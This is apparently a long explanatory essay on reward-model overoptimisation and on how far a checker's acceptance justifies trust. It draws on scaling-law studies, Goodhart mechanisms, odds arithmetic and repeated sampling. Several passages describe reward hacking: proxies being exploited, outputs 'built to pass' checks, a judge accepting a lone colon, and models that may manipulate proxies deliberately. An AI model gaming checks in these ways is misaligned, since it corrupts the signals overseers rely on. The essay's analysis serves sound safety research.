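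Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL divergence to chart how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. Then they optimised GPT-3 series language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

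The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the proxy, these curves fitted the average gold score:

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which is reached by choosing among about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000. They don't trust the reinforcement learning formula near the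 origin, where its slope is infinite.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small proxy gave the highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top response was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are noisy, and the study's smooth curves average over many of them. Still, the pothole score is a reminder that the gold standard was itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

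Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it began with better answers, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the model earlier, without raising the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

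They also found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a given number of nats of divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. An irrelevant change in style can increase the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can affect the scores a lot.

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves using the four Goodhart mechanisms. Regressional error of the kind in the table would never make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so the constant b, mainly to extremal error, which arises when optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Length could also mislead through the causal mechanism,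 since informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. The researchers thought their models were too weak for the adversarial mechanism to apply, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy on purpose. Rogero's more recent cases suggest that some models can now do this.

Quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjust a language model directly from people's choices between responses. It measured quality as the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than a reference summary. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the constraint was loose,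 quality often peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao had used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

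Aouad and colleagues model alignment as choosing from a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each response suits a given prompt with probability q. A policy that stays within K nats of a starting policy that is independent of the rewards can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2qM suit the prompt, so even perfect use of the data can gain at most √(2 log(1 + 2qM)) standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues show that one can get reasonably close to these limits by using all the comparisons on a small group of responses, which reveals the group's full ranking, and then choosing the best response in the group that suits the prompt.

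Suppose that q is 1%. With 100,000 comparisons, optimisation is worthwhile up to a divergence of about 7.6 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 5,400 responses, and the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, the limit rises to 9.9 nats, or the best of about 54,000 responses, but the maximum gain rises only to 4.5 standard deviations. A developer should therefore set the divergence budget according to the amount of data, and should expect little further gain from collecting more data of the same kind.

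In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the √log M curve fitted significantly better. With realistic label noise, the share of variation explained fell to about 95–96%.

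The evidence doesn't yet show what happens in practice, since the study used no human labels and tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of existing samples, not the training of a model. The theory also doesn't explain the fall in Gao's curves. In the construction that approaches the limits, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, which is equivalent to scores that have already been shrunk correctly. Optimising such a proxy further stops raising the true reward but never lowers it. The fall must therefore come from errors that a real proxy's scores don't discount.

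### Light and heavy tails

How bad those errors can get depends on how often very large ones occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true value plus error and distinguish two kinds of distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme values are much rarer in a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal.

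They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as you like. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original but occasionally produces an output whose reward is inflated by an enormous error. Suppose a model's outputs have an error above some level t in 10/t of cases, and it otherwise behaves as before. The table compares the divergence this requires when the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^(−t), which is light-tailed.

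| Level t | Share of outputs with an error above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one. With the light tail, the policy's KL divergence from the original model is about 10 nats at each level, and the smallest divergence that could produce the same gain is about 7.6. With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero, so a KL penalty can't limit the rise in reward. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence must have nearly the same average true value as the original model. The reward can then grow without limit with almost no change in true value, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

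The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which might let true value rise too. They think the bad outcome is more likely if the developer caps the divergence at a fixed level. A bounded reward rules out that outcome. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't make an enormous error, although it can still fail in other ways under repeated sampling or training. But bounding the reward can create a new misspecification. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward ignores the size of large losses has no reason to avoid them.

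If the error is light-tailed, the true value of the optimal policy rises without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty, provided that true value has no upper bound and the error is independent of it. Kwa and colleagues state the independence assumption in their discussion but not in the theorem, and they add that it seems to fail in practice.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much depends on the error being independent of true value. True value follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, yet strong selection on the score selects almost entirely for error. About 4 outputs in 10 million have a true value between −1 and 1 but score above 10 because of error, while fewer than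 one in 10²² have a true value above 10. However high the threshold, the average true value of the outputs that pass stays below about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the top of the noisy band.)

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's rewards looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model but were ambiguous on random text. The smaller model's rewards on random text also looked approximately normal. The researchers then searched for text that would get an extreme reward from Starling. A model that used the best result 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, so the low-divergence trick in the table was not available.

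This suggests that the errors in those two models were light-tailed but doesn't prove it. The rewards could be light-tailed even if the errors weren't, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, too many for any search to cover. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, there should be no overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found plenty. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, perhaps because the features that trigger large errors also make a response worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones. In any case, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

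### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. It uses the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* as its measure of distance, which is the average of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a model always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 1,000, KL is 6.9 and χ² is 999. In the heavy-tailed example above, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0024 between the first two rows, but χ² rises from about 100,000 to about 10 million, so a χ² penalty would still discourage that policy.

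Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the policy had to move further from the base policy for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.375, so improvement is not guaranteed. The formula subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy's usual behaviour, and this penalty shrinks as the correlation improves. The formula applies only when everything the new policy might do is something the base policy might also do.

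The distance between a policy and the base policy also has to account for the situations each one reaches. The usual KL penalty compares only their choices of action in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. The small differences accumulated until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

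In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −57,380, while training with the χ² penalty on situations and actions raised it to −1,150, not far from the −930 achieved by training on the true reward. The usual KL penalty on actions also did well, at −1,330, but it failed to improve on the base policy in the diabetes simulation. In RLHF, the base policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty scored 9.16. Training with the χ² penalty scored 16.94, only slightly better than the 16.81 with the KL penalty.

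These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate the correlation from a sample of the base policy's behaviour and could easily set the penalty too weak or too strong. Optimising safely can also mean giving up most of the possible improvement. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the best penalised method closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with more than four fifths in the traffic simulation.

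## How reliable a checker must be before its acceptance justifies trust

Someone acting on a single accepted output needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Bayes' theorem gives the answer most simply as odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 75% means odds of 3, or 3 to 1.

### The odds rule

Before any check, the odds that an output is correct are p/(1 − p). A share pβ of all outputs is correct and gets accepted, while a share (1 − p)α is wrong and gets accepted. Dividing one by the other gives

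odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × β/α.

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds by β/α, the likelihood ratio. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the ratio is 18. For the language-model checker in Gupta and Joshi's review, it is only about 2.5. If α and β are equal, the ratio is 1 and acceptance is no evidence of correctness either way. Aksu (2026) points out in *Odds Law* that a checker that accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones is still informative, because one can reverse its verdicts.

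For a fairly good checker, reducing α, the rate at which it accepts bad work, does much more to justify trust in its acceptance than increasing β, the rate at which it accepts good work. If α is 0.05, raising β from 0.9 to 1 increases the ratio β/α from 18 to 20, while halving α instead increases it to 36. A low β mainly causes the user to throw away good work.

The rule is exact if α and β describe the outputs being checked. Aksu states it for a checker whose errors are independent of the generator's errors, given whether the output is correct. That assumption would let a developer measure α on one generator's outputs and use the figure for another's, but it is often false.

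### Why "95% reliable" settles nothing

Suppose a vendor calls a checker "95% reliable", meaning that it accepts 5% of wrong outputs. The table shows how likely an accepted output is to be correct at different base rates if β is 0.9. The last column gives the α the checker would need for an accepted output to be 99% likely to be correct.

| Base rate p | Odds before | Odds after | Precision | α needed for 99% precision |
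|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 162 | 99.4% | 1 in 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18 | 94.7% | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 2 | 66.7% | 1 in 990 |
| 0.01 | 1/99 | 0.18 | 15.4% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1/999 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 1 in 110,000 |

If 1% of outputs are correct, 10,000 outputs include 100 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts 90% of correct outputs (β = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (α = 0.05) accepts 90 correct outputs and 495 wrong ones, so about 85% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. For 99% of accepted outputs to be correct, the odds that an accepted output is correct must be 99 to 1. The odds before checking are 1 to 99, and acceptance multiplies them by β/α, so β/α must be 99 × 99 = 9,801. With β still at 0.9, the checker can accept only about 1 in 11,000 wrong outputs.

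Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't help either. At p = 0.01, this checker gives the right verdict about 95% of the time. A program that rejected everything would be right 99% of the time, even though it would never accept a correct output.

The base rate can also fall as work proceeds. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that a checker accepts and retrains on them. Rediscovering something known adds nothing, so the relevant odds are the share of outputs that are new and correct divided by the share that are wrong. Suppose that half the outputs are wrong, β is 0.9, and the user wants at most 5% of additions to the collection to be wrong. If 10% of outputs are new and correct, α can be at most about 1 in 106. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 0.1% are new and correct,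 α can be at most about 1 in 10,600. A checker that was adequate at the start of a search may therefore fill the collection with errors later, even if the checker itself has not got worse, a problem that Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

Whether a given precision is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that accepting a correct output gains B, accepting a wrong one costs L, and rejecting an output is worth nothing. If an accepted output is correct with probability P, acting on it is worth PB − (1 − P)L on average. This is positive when the odds P/(1 − P) are greater than L/B. Using the odds rule, acting on the checker's acceptance pays when

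β/α > (L/B) × (1 − p)/p.

Aksu gives an equivalent result, known as Chow's rule, for a system that can decline to answer. The system should answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − (loss from declining)/(loss from a wrong answer).

Suppose a programmer receives suggestions from a model that is right 30% of the time. A correct suggestion saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10, so L/B is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5 × 0.7/0.3, or about 1.17. Even a checker with a ratio of 2.5 exceeds this threshold. Only 52% of the suggestions it accepts are correct, but each accepted suggestion saves 5.5 minutes on average. If the programmer accepted every suggestion without the checker, they would lose an average of one minute per suggestion.

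Now suppose a company lets a model change its payment system without human review. The model is right 90% of the time, a correct change saves $500 of an engineer's time, and a wrong one costs $1 million. L/B is 2,000, so the threshold is 2,000/9, or about 222. The "95% reliable" checker has a ratio of 18. The changes it accepts are 99.4% likely to be correct, yet the company loses an average of about $5,600 on each. With β at 0.9, α would have to be below about 1 in 250 to meet the threshold.

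The rule relies on averages, so it suits someone who makes many such decisions and can absorb the losses. If one wrong acceptance would bankrupt the company, gains from other acceptances can't make up for it, so the company should require a higher ratio than the formula gives. L must be the average loss from wrong outputs that pass the check, which may be worse than the ones it catches, since a bug that survives testing can do damage for months. Rejecting an output may also do harm, such as leaving a known security hole open, and that would lower the threshold.

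When L is unknown, the user can instead multiply B by the odds after acceptance to find the largest average loss at which accepting still breaks even. For the payment system this is $500 × 162, or $81,000. A user who can't say whether a wrong change would cost $10,000 or $1 million then only has to judge whether the average loss is above or below $81,000.

For a catastrophic L, the formula soon requires an α too small to establish by ordinary testing. If L is a billion times B and p is 0.9, α has to be about 1 in 120 million. Uncertainty about the checker itself then matters more than its measured error rate. If the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken and accepting everything, the probability that it accepts a given wrong output is at least 1 in 1,000, however well it did in testing. Reducing L, for example by making the change reversible, will often be easier than improving the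 checker that much.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

An eighteenth-century dispute about miracles involved the same calculation. The witness who reports an event corresponds to the checker, β is the probability of the report if the event happened, and α is the probability of the report if it didn't. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume compares how improbable a reported miracle is with how improbable it is that the witness is deceiving or deceived, and says he will "always reject the greater miracle".

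Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), argues that this maxim is nearly a tautology, because it means only that testimony makes a miracle credible if it makes the miracle more probable than not. The test is still hard to pass. Suppose an exception to a well-supported law of nature has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ before any testimony, and the witness would certainly report a real one. The report makes the exception more likely than not only if the probability of a false report is below about 10⁻²⁰.

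Until 1768, editions of Hume's essay made the stronger claim that no testimony for a miracle could possibly amount to a probability. That would follow if the prior probability of a miracle were exactly zero, since no likelihood ratio can raise zero odds. But a finite run of experience doesn't justify a probability of zero. If it did, as Earman argues, an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze would have to dismiss every report of ice.

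Richard Price, who helped publish Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied to Hume in 1767. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes him as using that work as a weapon. Price objected that people constantly, and rightly, believe reports of very improbable events. Any particular lottery result is extremely improbable before the draw, yet an ordinary report convinces us of it. He also imagined a newspaper that is right in two out of three of its reports of uncommon events, such as a person reaching the age of 100. If it printed nine such reports, six would be true, so it would be absurd to reject them all.

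Price was right about the lottery, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed why in an 1814 essay that Earman reprints. An urn contains the numbers 1 to 1,000, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that number 79 came up. If it did, the witness says so with probability 0.9. If it didn't, the witness must both make a mistake and pick 79 from the 999 numbers that didn't come up, with probability 0.1 × 1/999, or about 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/999 gives odds of 9 to 1, so the report is 90% likely to be true. With a million numbers, the prior odds would be about a thousand times lower, but a false report of 79 would also be about a thousand times rarer, so the report would still be 90% likely to be true.

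The argument depends on false reports being spread over many numbers. If the witness has bet on 79, and so announces 79 in one in nine false reports, the ratio falls to 81 and a report of 79 is only 7.5% likely to be true. Price recognized this, noting that we would easily believe a stranger who reported a certain number, but not someone who knew that the company had a wager on it.

In Laplace's second example, the urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces a white ball. A witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white", so α is 0.1 and the ratio is 9. The probability that the ball is white is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

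A bare accept/reject verdict works like the second urn. Whenever the checker errs on a wrong output, it gives the same answer, "accept", so its errors aren't spread over different answers. Price overlooked this difference. He wrote that when a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that a black ball was drawn, the report is 90% credible whether the heap has 33 black balls in 100, ten, or only one. If the witness misreports each colour one time in ten, the odds rule gives 82%, 50% and 8%.

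Price's newspaper example assumes the answer, because it stipulates that two thirds of the paper's uncommon stories are true. That figure is the paper's precision for such stories, so it already includes the base rate. Price admitted that his conclusion here was so plainly true "as to be trifling". In practice, though, one can also measure precision directly, instead of estimating α, β and p separately, by checking a sample of accepted outputs by hand. The sample must come from the same source and the same kind of task as the outputs one intends to trust.

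Some automatic checks do resemble the lottery. Suppose a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a second solver, who is right 90% of the time, works on it separately. If the second solver's mistakes are spread evenly over the other numbers, they match a given wrong answer about once in 10,000 attempts, so agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 9,000. If half of the second solver's mistakes repeat the first solver's, they match a wrong answer about once in 20 attempts, and agreement multiplies the odds by only about 18.

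Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument highly controversial. Much of the dispute concerns what Hume meant and what probabilities to assign to miracles and to honest mistakes. Neither question affects the arithmetic for a checker whose base rate and error rates are known.

### Published research as a checked output

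*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the odds rule to science. The outputs are hypotheses, and the checker is a test of statistical significance. Its α is the significance level, usually 0.05, and its β is the test's power, the probability of detecting a real effect. (Ioannidis uses β for the probability of missing one.) R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests, which equals p/(1 − p). A significant result is more likely true than false if R times the power exceeds α. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005), a response to the article, gives a simpler form of the formula, in which the odds after a study are R times the study's likelihood ratio.

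One of Ioannidis's examples is a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a 5% significance threshold, a variant that matters is 12 times as likely to give a significant result as one that doesn't. A significant result therefore raises the probability that a variant matters from 0.01% to only 0.12%. By contrast, when a good randomised trial tests a treatment that had an even chance of working, a positive finding is true about 85% of the time.

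These trials would do better still without bias, which Ioannidis models with a term u. This is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as positive, for example because they tried several subgroups and published the best one. He assumes that u is the same for true and false hypotheses. In the terms used here, bias changes both error rates:

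- biased α = α + u(1 − α)
- biased β = β + u(1 − β)

A bias of u = 0.1 raises α in the gene study from 0.05 to 0.145, but β only from 0.6 to 0.64. The ratio falls from 12 to 4.4, and the probability that a significant variant matters falls to 0.044%. For the trial, assuming 80% power, the same bias lowers the ratio from 16 to 5.7 and precision from 94% to 85%.

Larger studies can't remove this effect. Even if the test were perfect, with α at 0 and β at 1, the biased α would still equal u. In a reply to critics published under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) gives the resulting maximum precision as 1 − u/(R + u), or 91% when R is 1 and u is 0.1. Similarly, if a reporting fault makes a software test system record one in ten failing runs as a pass, better tests can't raise β/α above 10.

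The formula cannot establish the claim in the article's title. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but object that the argument is partly circular. They say the model weakens the evidence from studies so much that no study can provide more than modest support for a finding. Ioannidis replied that their methods are practically identical to his own, that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that his equations work for any significance level. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that other critics consider his assumptions too pessimistic. The dispute is mainly about R, u and the strength of typical evidence. Applying the odds rule to a checker raises the same difficulty,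 because a confident conclusion may come mostly from a guess about the base rate.

### Whose errors α describes

α depends on which wrong outputs the checker sees, because it is an average over them, though we have treated it as a fixed number so far. Earman makes the same point about witnesses. Religious enthusiasts in general may report false miracles much more often than a group determined to keep them out of the record, so an error rate measured on one group is a poor guide to the other's.

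Suppose that a checker has a β of 0.9 and accepts 1% of ordinary wrong outputs, but that some share of the wrong outputs has a feature that always gets them accepted. The C compiler made of stored answers in Zhao and colleagues' study was nearly such an output. The table shows the effect of increasing that share.

| Share of wrong outputs built to pass | α | β/α | Precision at p = 0.5 | Precision at p = 0.01 |
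|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 90 | 98.9% | 47.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 45 | 97.8% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 8.3 | 89.2% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1.8 | 64.1% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 47.4% | 0.9% |

Even if the checker's code stays the same, α, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, doubles when only one wrong output in 100 is built to pass. If all of them are, acceptance is very weak evidence against the output, because the checker accepts every wrong output but still rejects a tenth of the correct ones.

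An output may be "built to pass" because a person wrote it to fool the checker, or because training made the feature common when it scored well, even if the generator had no intent to deceive. In the lottery example, the wager gave the witness an interest in announcing 79. In AI training, the pressure acts on the outputs, and the checker may have no stake in the verdict. The effect on the odds is similar because in both cases false reports concentrate on the verdict that someone is about to trust.

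β can change with the source as well. A checker that compares characters has a lower β for a model that formats its answers differently from the reference answers. This mostly wastes good answers, whereas a change in α can make an accepted answer worthless.

A checker's reliability can be average-case or adversarial. *Average-case reliability* is measured by how often the checker accepts wrong outputs from a stated source, such as a particular model working on a particular set of tasks. *Adversarial reliability* is measured by how often it accepts wrong outputs chosen by an opponent who has searched for its weaknesses. In the worst case, this rate is the highest acceptance probability of any wrong output the opponent could submit. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same output, the worst-case rate is either 0 or 1. If such a checker accepts one wrong output in a million,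 its average-case α may be one in a million, but an opponent who finds that output can submit it every time.

A checker can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy for an opponent to fool. Some language-model judges, for example, have approved a single colon as an answer. Models trying to answer the question would hardly ever submit one, so a test on their answers could miss the fault. An opponent who knew about it would have no reason to submit anything else.

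Average-case reliability is enough when the model has had no chance to adapt to the checker and the tasks are like those used to measure α. Demanding worst-case reliability in that case would rule out nearly every useful checker, including human reviewers. When the generator has adapted, or might have, the user needs either a guarantee that holds against any opponent, which only some exact checkers can offer, or a limit on the share of wrong outputs that are built to pass. For the checker in the table, at a base rate of 0.5, precision stays above 95% only if that share is below about 3.8%. The user can't tell whether the share is that low from an average measured on ordinary mistakes.

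## What more attempts and more checks can achieve

Someone who doesn't trust a single accepted output can have the generator try again or add more checkers. Both usually help at first. But each extra attempt is also another chance for the checker to accept a wrong output, and extra checkers add little if they make the same mistakes as the first.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a generator makes N independent attempts at a task. The user submits one accepted output at random, or nothing if the checker rejects them all. The checker accepts any given attempt with probability

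s = pβ + (1 − p)α,

so it accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted output is correct with probability pβ/s, the checker's precision, no matter how many others passed. The probability of submitting a correct output is therefore

S = (pβ/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version that covers attempts by several models. The table uses p = 0.1, β = 1 and α = 0.05, so s is 0.145 and precision is 69%.

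| Attempts | At least one is correct | User submits a correct output | User submits a wrong output | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 18.6% | 8.3% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 31% | Under 0.1% |

With two attempts, the checker's errors barely reduce the success rate. With ten, at least one output is correct 65% of the time, but the user submits a correct one only 55% of the time. As the number of attempts grows further, the success rate levels off at 69%, because some output almost always passes the checker and 31% of the outputs that pass are wrong.

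With only one attempt, a checker can't raise the success rate, because S is then pβ, which is at most p. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, on SWE-bench Verified, filtering single attempts through a language-model checker lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. In return, the user submits fewer wrong fixes.

A user who can make many attempts can also use a stricter checker. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that drawing outputs until one passes takes 1/s attempts on average, or about 7 here. If a stricter threshold lowers β to 0.5 and α to 0.005, the average rises to about 18 attempts, but the ceiling on success rises from 69% to 92%. Their results also imply that submitting an output that passes, rather than an unchecked one, raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)(β − α)/s.

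The formula applies to a single task. If tasks vary in difficulty, using the average base rate overestimates the ceiling. For example, if p is 0.19 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the rest, the average is still 0.1, but the ceilings are 82% and 17%. They average 50%, not the 69% that the average base rate gives.

Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average competition mathematics problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced a correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Splitting the attempts with a second model, Gemma-7B, added only 1.6 percentage points, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that the gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently.

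### Submitting the highest score

If the checker gives scores, the user can submit the highest-scoring output instead of a random accepted one. The ceiling is then the share of top-scoring outputs that are correct. In the example above, the checker accepts 100 correct outputs and 45 wrong ones out of every 1,000. If 60 of the correct outputs and 5 of the wrong ones share the top score, the ceiling rises to 92%. If 5 correct and 10 wrong outputs share it, the ceiling falls to 33%. In that second case, more attempts eventually make the result worse, because one of the wrong outputs with the top score becomes more likely to turn up.

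Iyengar combined scores from many language-model judges and reward models, and found that submitting the top-scoring answer did better than a simpler method on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random answer that judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers accepted on a single judge's verdict.

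Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that may explain why this is hard to foresee. With unlimited attempts, success depends on how the checker behaves at thresholds so strict that it accepts almost no wrong outputs, and measurements from a few attempts can't predict its behavior there.

### Weak models and weak tests

Iyengar builds on *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which showed that a precision ceiling can prevent a weak model from catching up with a strong one. The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with a few tests per problem. Other researchers had written much larger test suites for the same problems. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as correct if it also passed the larger suite. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model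 on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

One problem was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Repeated attempts can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct, so these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the same reasoning applies to any two models whose figures compare this way.

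The size of the gap in practice is less certain. Most of it came from problems with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems. The larger suites are also sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that inspected MBPP programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that only about half were wrong. Some problems don't specify what to do in unusual cases, such as an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expected this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this.

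### When to stop trying

Stroebl and colleagues also ran the HumanEval experiment with a penalty for submitting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though making more attempts carried no penalty of its own.

When the user doesn't know how hard a task is, another attempt becomes less worthwhile after each rejection, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one, where wrong acceptances are more common. If the user knew the difficulty, another attempt would either always be worthwhile or never be, because each new attempt at a given task has the same chance of success as the last.

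Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table follows from these figures, and its last two columns are percentages of all tasks.

| Attempt | Chance the task is hard, given earlier rejections | Correct submissions added | Wrong submissions added |
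|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

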